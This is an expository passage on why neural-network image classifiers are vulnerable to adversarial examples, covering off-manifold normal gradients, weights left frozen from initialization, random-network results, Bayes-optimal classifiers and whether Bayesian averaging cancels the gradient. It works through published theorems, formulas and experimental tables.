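The data barely constrain a function off the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues make this precise with an extension lemma from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). For any smooth function f on the manifold and any smoothly varying field of normal vectors v along it, some smooth function F on the whole input space agrees with f on the manifold and has v as its normal gradient there.

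For a flat manifold, the construction takes one line. Let u be the coordinates along the manifold and s the d − k coordinates that measure how far a point lies off it, and set

$$F(u,s)=f(u)+v(u)\cdot s$$

At s = 0 the last term is zero, so F equals f and has the same slopes along the manifold. The slopes in the s directions are the entries of v. The functions F₊ and F₋ have this form, with v equal to about 7.07 and −7.07 respectively. On a curved manifold, one builds such a function on each of many small patches and blends the functions using smooth weights that add up to 1.

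F need not be a neural network, so Bortolussi and colleagues combine the lemma with an approximation theorem. On a bounded region, wide networks whose neurons have a smooth, bounded and non-constant response can match the values and gradients of any smooth function as closely as one likes. They conclude that for any point x on the manifold and any normal vector v, there are two settings of the weights that fit the data, one giving the network a normal gradient of v at x and the other −v. The theorem they use guarantees this only to within an arbitrarily small tolerance.

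Carbone and colleagues had used a more local construction. They start from a trained network and add a small bump that is zero both on the manifold and outside a small ball around x. With the right shape, the bump reverses the normal gradient at x without affecting the fit. A different point may need a different bump, and so different weights.

As in the plane example, more data from the same manifold can't rule out any of these functions. But these constructions only prove that such functions exist. The one a network learns depends on its initial weights and training, and the Bayesian argument requires opposite normal gradients to be equally likely, not just possible.

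### When the loss is exactly zero, so is its whole gradient

A smooth function that is never negative has a minimum wherever it equals zero, and its gradient at a minimum is zero in every direction. So if the loss at x is exactly zero, its normal gradient at x is zero too. With a smooth loss, there are therefore no points of the kind described in the corollary of Carbone and colleagues, where a perfect network has a nonzero loss gradient.

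With squared loss, the reason is visible in the formula. For a network f and a label y, which the attacker holds fixed,

$$L=\tfrac12\,(f(x)-y)^2,\qquad \nabla_xL=(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by the remaining error. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the two gradients are proportional, but the factor is zero at a perfect fit. FGSM with squared loss therefore cannot find the adversarial example for F₊ at (0.4, 0.6) when it starts from (0.5, 0.5), which is a pure case of gradient masking.

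The slightest error restores the gradient's signs, which are all that FGSM uses. Add a constant error e to F₊ and attack (0.5, 0.5) again with a radius of 0.1:

| Error e | Loss | Where FGSM steps | Output there | Class flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.0000005 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.501 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | stays at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | no |
| +0.001 | 0.0000005 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.501 | no |

If the error is positive, the attack raises the loss by pushing the output further up, away from the other class. So whether the attack succeeds depends on the sign of an error too small to affect accuracy. PGD avoids the problem at zero error if it starts from several random points near x, because the error at those points isn't zero, and some of the starts will lead towards (0.4, 0.6).

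Shrinking the error e does not make the loss gradient normal to the manifold. In this example, the gradient is e times (5.5, −4.5), which points about 6° away from the normal for every nonzero e. It has a component along the line because the network's output must change along the line to match the correct output.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss never reaches zero. For two classes with labels y = ±1, let z(x) be the network's output before its conversion to a probability, and p the probability it gives to the correct class. Then

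$$L=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,z(x)}\big)=-\log p,\qquad \nabla_xL=-y\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x z(x)$$

The factor 1 − p is positive for any finite output, so the gradient, however small, always points towards a lower output for the correct class. FGSM therefore doesn't step in the wrong direction, as it can with squared loss. But in 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once yz exceeds about 17, and a program that computes 1 − p from the rounded value gets a gradient of zero.

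Cross-entropy creates a different problem for the theory. If the classes don't overlap, a perfect classifier can always lower its loss by scaling up its output, so no finite weights minimize the loss. The supplement extends the convergence theorem to cross-entropy, but Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden prove that theorem for squared loss and assume that the weights settle.

The geometric conclusion still holds if we apply it to the network's output. Along any path on the manifold, a perfect network and the correct function have the same values, so they also have the same slopes. The output's tangential gradient is therefore correct, and any additional sensitivity is normal to the manifold, which is possible only if k < d. If a classifier's target is constant on each class, such as +1 and −1, the tangential gradient is zero and the entire output gradient is normal.

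The earlier *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) avoids the difficulty by assuming that the expected loss is constant on the manifold near x, but not necessarily zero. For instance, if a classifier has yz = 4 throughout a class, its cross-entropy is about 0.018 everywhere on that class. The tangential gradient of the loss is then zero, while the normal gradient is about 0.018 times that of z and can point in any direction off the manifold.

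### Mistakes along the manifold

Real networks don't fit the whole distribution, so some attacks can succeed without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed input that the network gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. This excludes changes that turn one class into another. In the plane example, moving along the line from (0.05, 0.05) to (−0.05, −0.05) changes the output's sign, but it doesn't produce an adversarial example because the correct class changes too.

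Searching for such errors requires knowing the manifold. Stutz and colleagues built a data set with a known manifold from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, using random settings for shift, shear, scale and rotation. A differentiable program generates each 28-by-28 image from these settings, so an attacker can follow gradients in the settings instead of the pixels. For handwritten digits, clothing and faces, they trained a generative model for each class to approximate the manifold. They then trained convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 on the pixels and with changes of up to 0.3 in the generator's inputs.

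The ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the closest image on the letters' manifold to each attacked image, they nearly always got back the original. By itself, this evidence is as weak as the angles around the concentric circles, because they held typeface and letter fixed, so only 6 of the 784 directions lie along the manifold.

The effect of more training data is better evidence. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks on the letters hardly changed. This fits the geometric argument that more samples correct the network only along the manifold. For the other data sets, the on-manifold results are only as reliable as the generative models, and the link to test error was weaker for clothing.

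### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

If the classes overlap, no classifier reaches zero error. The Bayes-optimal classifier achieves the lowest possible error by choosing the more probable class at every input. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) asked when even this classifier is easy to attack.

In one model, each class is a mixture of flat, low-dimensional pieces with a little independent noise in every pixel. The noise gives every image some probability under both classes, so the more probable class is defined off the manifold too. If the noise has the same strength σ in both classes, and the pieces are otherwise comparable, then as σ shrinks, the optimal classifier comes closer to simply picking the class with the nearest piece. If pieces of different classes are at least D apart, almost no input then changes class under an ℓ₂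 perturbation smaller than D/2. The input dimension d doesn't appear in this bound.

Unequal noise can reverse the result. If two equally common classes in one dimension both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.5, their densities are equal at ±0.028. The optimal classifier therefore assigns points between these values to the narrow class and points outside them to the wide class. It is right about 97.5% of the time, yet every correctly classified point of the narrow class is within 0.028 of a boundary. This distance goes to zero as the narrow class gets narrower. In the limit, one class lies on a thin surface surrounded by the other, so the classes touch.

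Whether these are adversarial examples depends on the definition. Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a success. Under the definition of Stutz and colleagues, the optimal classifier has no adversarial examples, because it always chooses the more probable class. Adversarial risk keeps the original label, so a different classifier does better. Under attacks of radius 0.1, the boundaries at ±0.028 give an error of about 60%. Moving them to about ±0.13 reduces this to 18%, but raises the error without attacks from 2.5% to 10%. The conflict can be smaller, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the boundary that is best under attack lies near the ordinary optimal one.

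To compare trained networks with the optimum, Richardson and Weiss fitted their model to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from it to create 15 two-class tasks with a known optimal classifier. With equal noise of σ = 0.01, fooling the optimal classifier for smiling faces took an average ℓ₂ change of 3.1, which visibly altered the face. When they added a noisy outlier component with σ = 0.5 to each class, an almost invisible change of 0.8 was enough.

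They then trained a convolutional network and two support vector machines on the equal-noise data, where a robust and accurate classifier certainly exists. One machine was linear, and the other used a radial kernel, which compares an input with training images by distance. The average ℓ₂ change needed to fool each classifier was:

| Task | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial-kernel machine |
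|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In all 15 of these tasks, the convolutional network classified essentially all unperturbed test images correctly but was less robust than the optimum. Richardson and Weiss made the network wider and deeper and trained it on up to a million images, but its robustness did not improve significantly. So in this setting, neither the data distribution nor a shortage of samples explains the weakness.

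A better attack could only lower these figures, so it is certain that the convolutional network is weak but not that the radial-kernel machine is robust. A separate measurement supports the optimal classifier's figures. When the task was telling men from women, the average distance from an image to the nearest piece of the other class was 6.2, and half of that, 3.1, is close to the 3.3 that the attack needed.

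On real photographs, the radial-kernel machine also withstood larger changes than the convolutional network, but its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on average for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Real classes may also have unequal noise, so the data could still cause part of the weakness of networks trained on photographs.

The convolutional networks were still vulnerable, even though the noise gives these images codimension zero. In a direction that leaves the pieces, the noise typically moves a digit image by 0.01, while an attack on the network that separates 0 from 6 moves it by 1.84 in total. Almost no training image lies that far out, so the noisy data constrain the network there little more than noiseless data would. For an attack of radius ε, it matters whether the data vary by as much as ε in a given direction, not just whether they vary.

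## How large is the gradient off the data manifold after training?

The data determine a network's output on the manifold but not its normal gradient, so the normal gradient must depend on the network's initialization and training. If the data lie on a flat sheet through the origin, gradient descent leaves the weights that respond to a step off the sheet at their random initial values, so we can calculate the size of the normal gradient.

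### Weights that never change

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so their value is zero. A hidden neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, and for a corner pixel the product is zero whatever the weight is. The weight therefore does not affect the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value. If an attacker brightens the pixel, the network's output can depend on that random value.

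The same is true of every direction that the data don't use. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0),$$

where σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A gradient step of size η on a training input xⱼ with label yⱼ = ±1 changes the weights of neuron i by

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,L'\big(y_jN(x_j)\big)\,y_j\,u_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^\top x_j>0]\;x_j .$$

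The factor in front of the last xⱼ is a single number, so the change in wᵢ is a multiple of xⱼ. After any number of steps, wᵢ has therefore moved by a linear combination of training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, so does this combination, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace, written ŵᵢ, keeps its initial value. This holds exactly at any width, however far the rest of wᵢ moves. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) built their theory on this fact in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

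This depends on the optimiser. Adam and RMSProp, two popular variants of gradient descent, divide each coordinate of the gradient by its recent typical size. If the data lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the gradient for wᵢ points along (1, 2), but Adam's first step is equally large in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1) and leaves the line. Adam leaves ŵᵢ unchanged only when the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes, as with the black pixels. The Vector Institute's *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* compares plain stochastic gradient descent with both variants on seven image data sets. The three reached similar test accuracy but differed noticeably in robustness. Weight components normal to the subspace may explain part of the difference, but this comparison can't isolate their effect.

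At a point x on the subspace, the gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, those with positive input. Its normal part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the same neurons. Which neurons are active doesn't depend on the ŵᵢ, because ŵᵢ·x = 0, and for the same reason the whole course of training doesn't depend on them. After training, they are still independent Gaussian vectors. If the initial weights had variance 1/d, then

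$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_{\!\perp}N(x)\|^2=\frac{d-k}{d}\sum_{i\ \text{active}}u_i^2 .$$

The direction is random, and the opposite one was equally likely, which is why averaging over initialisations might cancel it.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 784, k = 10, and the input has length 28, so that a typical entry has size 1. Suppose also that the squares of the output weights add up to 1, with half of that total on active neurons. The expected squared length of the normal gradient is then (774/784) × ½ ≈ 0.494, so its length is about 0.70. Because the normal gradient has 774 random components, its length varies by only 2 or 3% from one initialisation to another.

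When the output at x is 1, a step of length 1.4 against the normal gradient brings it to zero, to first order, because the slope is 0.70 per unit of distance. That step is 5% of the input's length. Random noise has much less effect, as is well known. A random direction off the subspace has a typical slope of only 0.025, so the same estimate gives a distance of about 40, which is longer than the input itself.

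Before training, the straight-line estimate should be accurate because the slope hardly changes along the step. The inputs to the hidden neurons have a standard deviation of 1, and a step of 1.4 changes each by about 0.05, so only about 1.6% of the neurons in a wide network switch on or off. Training could make the estimate worse by pushing many neurons close to their switching point.

### A proof that the output flips

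Melamed and colleagues proved that a normal gradient of roughly this size is present with overwhelming probability. If half of the neurons are active, their bounds for the example are 0.50 and 0.99. A large gradient at x doesn't guarantee that the output changes sign, because the neurons that switch on might counteract the attack. They therefore proved separately that a sign change exists.

Their network has output weights fixed at ±1/√m, and gradient descent or its stochastic version trains only the hidden layer, with logistic loss. The training points can be arranged in any way within the subspace, but the codimension must be large compared with the width:

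$$d-k\;\ge\;32\,(m-1)\log(m^2d).$$

For any x on the subspace, there is then a normal perturbation z that flips the sign of the output, with

$$\|z\|\;\le\;8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{m_{\text{opp}}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-k}},$$

where m_opp is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other class. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−(d−k)/16) + d^(−1/2)).

Instead of the gradient direction, the proof uses the sum of the ŵᵢ of all neurons, active or not, each with the sign of its output weight. A step along this sum raises the input of every neuron that favours one class and lowers the input of every neuron that favours the other, so any neuron that switches on moves the output in the intended direction. This works when the codimension d − k exceeds the width m, because the squared length of each ŵᵢ, about (d − k)/d, is then larger than its overlap with the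 sum of all the others, about √((d − k)m)/d. The direction is the same for every x, apart from its sign, so adding or subtracting enough of a single pattern can flip the classification of any input on the subspace.

The constants are very loose. With d = 784 and k = 10, the condition on the codimension allows at most three hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and favour the other class, the bound on ‖z‖ for an output of 1 is about 45, well over the input's length of 28. Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a technical limitation of their proof. The theorem is useful for understanding how the distance scales, but the first-order estimate is a better guide to its size.

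### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If random initial weights cause the problem, smaller ones should reduce it. The normal gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial first-layer weights. In the example, reducing their variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) lowers the gradient from 0.70 to about 0.018. The input would then have to move a distance of about 56, twice its length, to bring an output of 1 to zero, although a straight-line estimate is unreliable over that distance.

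Weight decay has a similar effect, but it acts gradually. Each step multiplies all the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Training on the data restores the useful part of wᵢ but not ŵᵢ, so after T steps ŵᵢ is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial size. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, ŵᵢ is still 90% of its initial size after 1,000 steps. Making it as small as the smaller initialisation above does takes about 37,000 steps.

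Melamed and colleagues first tried both remedies on seven points along the line x₁ = x₂ in the plane, the same line as in the example of F₊ and F₋. With a standard initialisation, the decision boundary of a network with 100 hidden neurons passed close to the data. The boundary was much farther away when they divided the initial weights by three or added weight decay. Five-layer networks behaved the same way, even though all their layers were trained.

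Melamed and colleagues ran a more informative test in 784 dimensions. They trained three-layer networks on points from a sphere in a low-dimensional subspace, and on MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. As the initial weights shrank, the distance needed to change the label grew for attacks at right angles to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed for attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence that the weights left over from initialization caused the weakness in these networks. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because unprojected digits don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace.

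### When all the weights are random

Before training, every weight is random, and several groups have proved that such networks have adversarial examples almost everywhere. These results matter here because part of the randomness survives training on flat data. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, considered a fixed input x of length √d, first-layer weights of variance 1/d and output weights aᵢ of variance 1/m. With gᵢ = wᵢ·x for the input to neuron i, they obtained an exact expression for the gradient:

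$$\nabla f(x)=\alpha_\parallel x+\alpha_\perp z_\perp,\qquad \alpha_\parallel=\frac1d\sum_i g_ia_i\sigma'(g_i),\qquad \alpha_\perp^2=\frac1d\sum_i a_i^2\,\sigma'(g_i)^2 .$$

Here z⊥ is a standard Gaussian vector with its component along x removed. The argument is the same as for frozen weights, except that the line through x replaces the data subspace. Whether a neuron is active depends on wᵢ only through gᵢ, so the rest of wᵢ remains random and independent.

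Since α⊥ is about 1/√d and z⊥ has a length of about √d, the gradient's length is of order 1 in any dimension. The output is also of order 1, so its sign flips at a distance of order 1, or about 1/√d of the input's length. For ReLU networks, the gradient's length and the output's standard deviation are both about 0.71, and to first order half of all random networks change sign within a distance of 0.67 from x. That distance is 2.4% of the input's length at d = 784 and 0.17% at d = 150,528, the size of a standard ImageNet picture.

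This result holds at any width, though proving that took several papers. In Montanari and Wu's account, Daniely and Shacham needed each layer to be small relative to the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed that condition for networks with one hidden layer, but with ReLU they allowed at most exp(d^0.24) neurons, which is about 140 when d = 784. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to more layers, still with a limit on the width. Montanari and Wu removed the limit, so their theorem also covers Gaussian processes, which untrained networks become at infinite width, and these are not robust either.

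The effect of depth is less well understood. The theorem for multilayer networks assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as d grows. Bartlett and colleagues gave an example of a random network with depth exponential in d whose output is nearly constant, so a gradient step can't flip it. But that network puts every input in the same class. If a network gives each class a fixed share of the sphere, most points lie near a boundary at any depth, by concentration of measure. A single gradient step may still fail to cross that boundary, because the function becomes rougher as layers are added.

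*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. If each position has c channels, some perturbation no larger than about 1/√c times the input's norm flips the sign of the output. For ReLU networks, the result requires constant depth. For odd activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, the first layer must be random and convolutional, but the later layers can be arbitrary. The proof applies the same rotation to the channels at every position, which leaves the distribution over random networks unchanged. It doesn't provide an attack, and colour photographs have only three channels per pixel, too few for the guarantee to be meaningful.

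### Does the effect disappear with longer training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover initial weights can't be the main cause, because their effect disappears once training converges. With logistic loss and separable classes, the weights grow without bound, and their direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution, which is a combination of training inputs and so has no component perpendicular to the subspace. The leftover component doesn't shrink, but it becomes a negligible share of the weights. In the worked example, the normal gradient stays at 0.70 while the output keeps growing, so the boundary moves farther from the data.

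The objection is correct, but convergence is slow because the slope of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the output grows. If the output of a correctly classified point rises in proportion to that slope, starting from zero, the example develops as follows:

| Output | Logistic loss | First-order distance to a flip | Share of input length | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 5% | 1 |
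| 3.9 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 20% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 14 | 51% | 8,100 |

A loss of 0.02 is realistic for a trained classifier, and at that loss an attacker must change the input by 20% of its length to fool the classifier. The leftover weights therefore make the classifier in this example vulnerable, but much less so than image classifiers, which invisible perturbations can fool.

Haldar and colleagues propose a model in which the weakness survives convergence. The data form q clusters, each spread over k dimensions, and each cluster also has its own random shift in all d dimensions, with variance τ² per coordinate. The shifts help to tell the classes apart, so training builds them into the weights and creates sensitivity off the shared k-dimensional subspace. If c is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class, a normal perturbation changes the predicted class with

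$$\|z_\perp\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{k}{c\sqrt{q\,(d-k)\,\tau^2}}\right),\qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{\log(d-k)}}{c\,(d-k)\,\tau}\right).$$

Their assumptions keep τ² below a multiple of k/d. When τ² shrinks at that rate, the ℓ₂ bound levels off as d grows, while the ℓ∞ bound goes to zero because the same total change is spread over more coordinates. The bound of Melamed and colleagues also levels off, since its factor √(d/(d−k)) is already 1.006 at d = 784. Random networks seem to follow a different law only because their inputs get longer as d grows, which makes the relative distance fall as 1/√d.

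In simulations with k = 100, Haldar and colleagues searched for the attack strength that reduced accuracy to 10%. As d grew, unrestricted attacks pointed increasingly off the manifold. Smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly, as expected if training itself created the sensitivity.

They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises d without adding information. The convolutional networks they trained on these images became easier to attack, until the effect levelled off. They then raised the resolution of photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side, which increased the input dimension from 12,288 to 307,200. Estimates of the data's own dimension barely changed (the highest of the three rose from 29 to 31). All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution lost more accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of the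 same radius.

The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so training changes the weights on a constant grey pixel but not those on a black one. In a fully connected network, the weights on a grey pixel act like an extra bias, an adjustable constant in each neuron's input, except that an attacker can alter it. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks were trained on images with extra inserted pixels. Resetting these pixels to their training values after an attack restored most of the robustness, so the attacks had worked almost entirely through them. Training had made the loss steep in these directions, and random weights left over from initialization would not explain that steepness on their own.

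### Directions in which the data vary only slightly

Real images lie only approximately in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal directions account for 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller. Weights in these low-variance directions change during training, but slowly.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, analysed this for logistic regression and for linear networks with two layers. Let the data have standard deviation σ∥ along the manifold and a much smaller σ⊥ off it. The curvature of the loss in each direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data there. Gradient descent has to keep its step size below about 1/σ∥², or it overshoots in the directions with high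 variance. Each step then removes only a share of about σ⊥²/σ∥² of the remaining error in the off-manifold weights:

$$\text{steps needed off the manifold}\;\gtrsim\;\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2}\times\text{steps needed along it}.$$

If the data vary 1% as much off the manifold as along it, the off-manifold weights take about 10,000 times as many steps to converge as the on-manifold weights. This time goes to infinity as σ⊥ goes to zero, so the order of limits matters again. The off-manifold weights converge for every positive σ⊥ if training time goes to infinity first, but they stay frozen if σ⊥ reaches zero first.

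Slow convergence is harmful when the classes overlap along the manifold. If they don't, the network can separate them robustly using the directions it learns quickly. But when a small share ν of the data overlaps, these directions can reduce the loss only to about ν log 2. Training may then appear to have converged before the network has learned the low-variance features it would need for the remaining cases.

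The theory predicts that robustness should keep improving long after the loss has become tiny, and should improve faster with second-order optimisers, which take longer steps where the curvature is small. Haldar and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks without adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but robust accuracy kept rising over 1,000 epochs. With an approximate second-order method, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, whereas Mądry and colleagues had measured 3.5% for a normally trained MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of Adam gave about 60% at a radius of 8/255.

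These figures are surprisingly high. The one for CIFAR-10 exceeds the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for an adversarially trained network. But they come from PGD attacks, and thousands of epochs at almost zero loss may make the outputs large enough for rounding to cause gradient masking. An attack on the raw outputs would avoid this problem. The longer training also did not improve the robustness of networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network.

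### Curved data, convolutions and moving features

On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one point can be tangential at another, and training inputs from elsewhere can change the weights along it. Only the weights along directions perpendicular to all of the data do not change. For example, when the two concentric circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are placed in 501 dimensions, each point has 500 normal directions. In a fully connected first layer, gradient descent changes the weights along the radius but never along the other 499 directions, which are perpendicular to the plane of the circles. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small normal perturbations exist on curved manifolds.

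The argument doesn't apply to convolutional networks, for a different reason. Their first-layer filters act on small patches, so each update is a combination of patches instead of whole images. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 numbers, and patches from ordinary photographs vary in all 27 directions. Training can therefore change every component of a first-layer filter of this size, even if the images themselves lie on a thin manifold. As a result, Daniely's theorem about random convolutional networks doesn't carry over to trained ones as the results for fully connected networks do.

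Learning features, however, does not change the frozen weights in a fully connected network of any depth trained by gradient descent on data in a linear subspace. Let bᵢ be the sensitivity of the network's output at x to the input of first-layer neuron i. Training can change the bᵢ by any amount, but it cannot make them depend on the frozen weights. The expected squared length of the normal gradient is therefore ‖b‖²(d − k)/d, which reduces to the earlier formula when there is one hidden layer.

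In a very wide network, ‖b‖ depends on the scaling. In the kernel regime, each bᵢ is about 1/√m, so ‖b‖ stays roughly constant and the worked example has a normal gradient of 0.70 at any width. In the mean-field regime, each bᵢ is about 1/m, so the normal gradient shrinks as 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons and output weights of about 1, it would be 0.007, and in the infinite-width limit it is zero. An attacker can then exploit only higher-order effects, which become important when the perturbation is about as long as the input. For a perfect fit, Carbone and colleagues rely mainly on a theorem from the mean-field regime. On flat data, the leftover normal gradient therefore vanishes in a single infinitely wide network of that kind, without averaging over several networks.

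## Does averaging over every network that fits the data cancel that gradient?

The normal gradient left over from random initial weights is equally likely to point either way, so averaging over many networks should cancel it. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks do this automatically, even on curved manifolds. Bortolussi and colleagues later proved it for very wide networks when the data lie in a linear subspace. However, their proof also covers some single networks without Bayesian averaging.

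### Averaging over a posterior

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights w, whereas Bayesian training ends with a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a prior p(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood p(D | w), which is the probability of the labels in the training data D if the weights are w. Rescaling the product so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior, and the prediction is the average output under the posterior:

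$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w),\qquad \bar f(x)=\int f(x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

Two networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same likelihood, so the data can't change their relative weight in the average. In the plane example, F₊ and F₋ agree everywhere on the line, so if F₊ is twice as probable as F₋ under the prior, it is still twice as probable under the posterior, however many samples there are.

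To fool a Bayesian network, an attacker has to change the prediction averaged over the posterior. FGSM therefore averages the loss gradient over the posterior and then takes the sign.

### A partner for every network

Carbone and colleagues start from their two results about networks that fit the data perfectly. The loss gradient of such a network has no tangential part, and for each one there is another that fits equally well but has the opposite normal gradient at the point under attack. They argue that if the prior is uninformative, meaning uniform or a very wide Gaussian, all perfectly fitting networks have the same posterior weight. The normal gradients then cancel in pairs, so the average gradient is zero almost everywhere on the manifold.

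The last step doesn't follow, because the fact that a partner exists doesn't determine how much weight it gets in the average. In the plane example, the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the line whenever its weights are (½ + c, ½ − c). Its normal slope is then √2·c, so every c has a partner −c. Under a Gaussian prior centred at (0, 0), c and −c are equally probable, so the average function is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has no normal slope.

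If the prior is instead centred at (1, 0), the most probable weights that fit the data are (1, 0), where c = ½. The average function is then x₁, with a normal slope of 0.71. Every function still has its partner, but the slopes don't cancel in the average, however wide the Gaussian is.

Priors for neural networks are usually centred at zero, but in general that isn't enough to make the normal gradients cancel in the average. A network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so the weights that produce a certain normal gradient may take up more of the weight space than those that produce the opposite one. A uniform prior doesn't solve this, and over unbounded weights it isn't a probability distribution.

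Bortolussi and colleagues, the same six researchers, describe the earlier step as a conjecture and state the missing condition, that the weights with a given normal gradient must have the same total probability as the weights with the same loss and the opposite gradient. Their new theorem also concerns the gradient of the output rather than the loss. This matters because a smooth loss that is exactly zero already has zero gradient in each network, leaving nothing for averaging to cancel.

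### The Gaussian-process proof

The new proof avoids having to count networks, because at infinite width the average has an explicit formula.

The prior approaches a Gaussian process as the network gets wider. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) establishes this for networks with several hidden layers. In a fully connected network, the weights have no preferred direction in input space, so the kernel K(x, x′) can depend only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. It can therefore be written as a function g of the three inner products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′.

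The next step goes from the prior to the posterior. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a fixed training set, a network's exact posterior converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process as the network widens. Averages over the posterior may still fail to converge, because a tiny share of networks with enormous outputs could shift them. Hron and colleagues give an extra condition that rules this out, while Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the normal gradient is bounded in the sense they need.

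For regression with Gaussian label noise of variance s², the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training input:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=\big(K(X,X)+s^2I\big)^{-1}y .$$

Here K(X, X) is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs, and y is the list of labels. The coefficients αᵢ don't depend on x, so only the kernels contribute to the gradient. By the chain rule,

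$$\nabla_x K(x,x_i)=2\,D_1g\;x+D_2g\;x_i ,$$

where D₁g and D₂g are the derivatives of g with respect to x·x and x·xᵢ. Both are plain numbers, so the gradient of each kernel is a combination of the vectors x and xᵢ. If the data manifold is a linear subspace, it contains x, every xᵢ and all their combinations. The gradient of the average therefore lies in the subspace, and its normal part is zero.

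This calculation holds for any number of training points n, however well or badly the average fits them, and even if the labels are wrong. In this respect the later theorem is much stronger than the 2020 claim, which required unlimited data and a perfect fit. However, the later theorem requires a linear subspace instead of an arbitrary smooth manifold.

In classification, a Gaussian process z(x) produces a score, which a further function converts into a probability. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, but the labels affect z(x) only through the scores at the training inputs. The posterior mean of z(x) is therefore K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹ times the vector of posterior mean scores at those inputs. This is again a weighted sum of kernels, so its normal gradient is also zero.

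The subspace has to pass through the origin. If every image has the same grey border, for example, the data lie on a sheet that misses the origin, and x and xᵢ share a component perpendicular to it. Under the formula, the gradient can then have a normal component, but only in the direction that brightens or darkens the whole border. Kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs don't have this problem, because their gradients are combinations of the differences x − xᵢ.

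### The same result at any width

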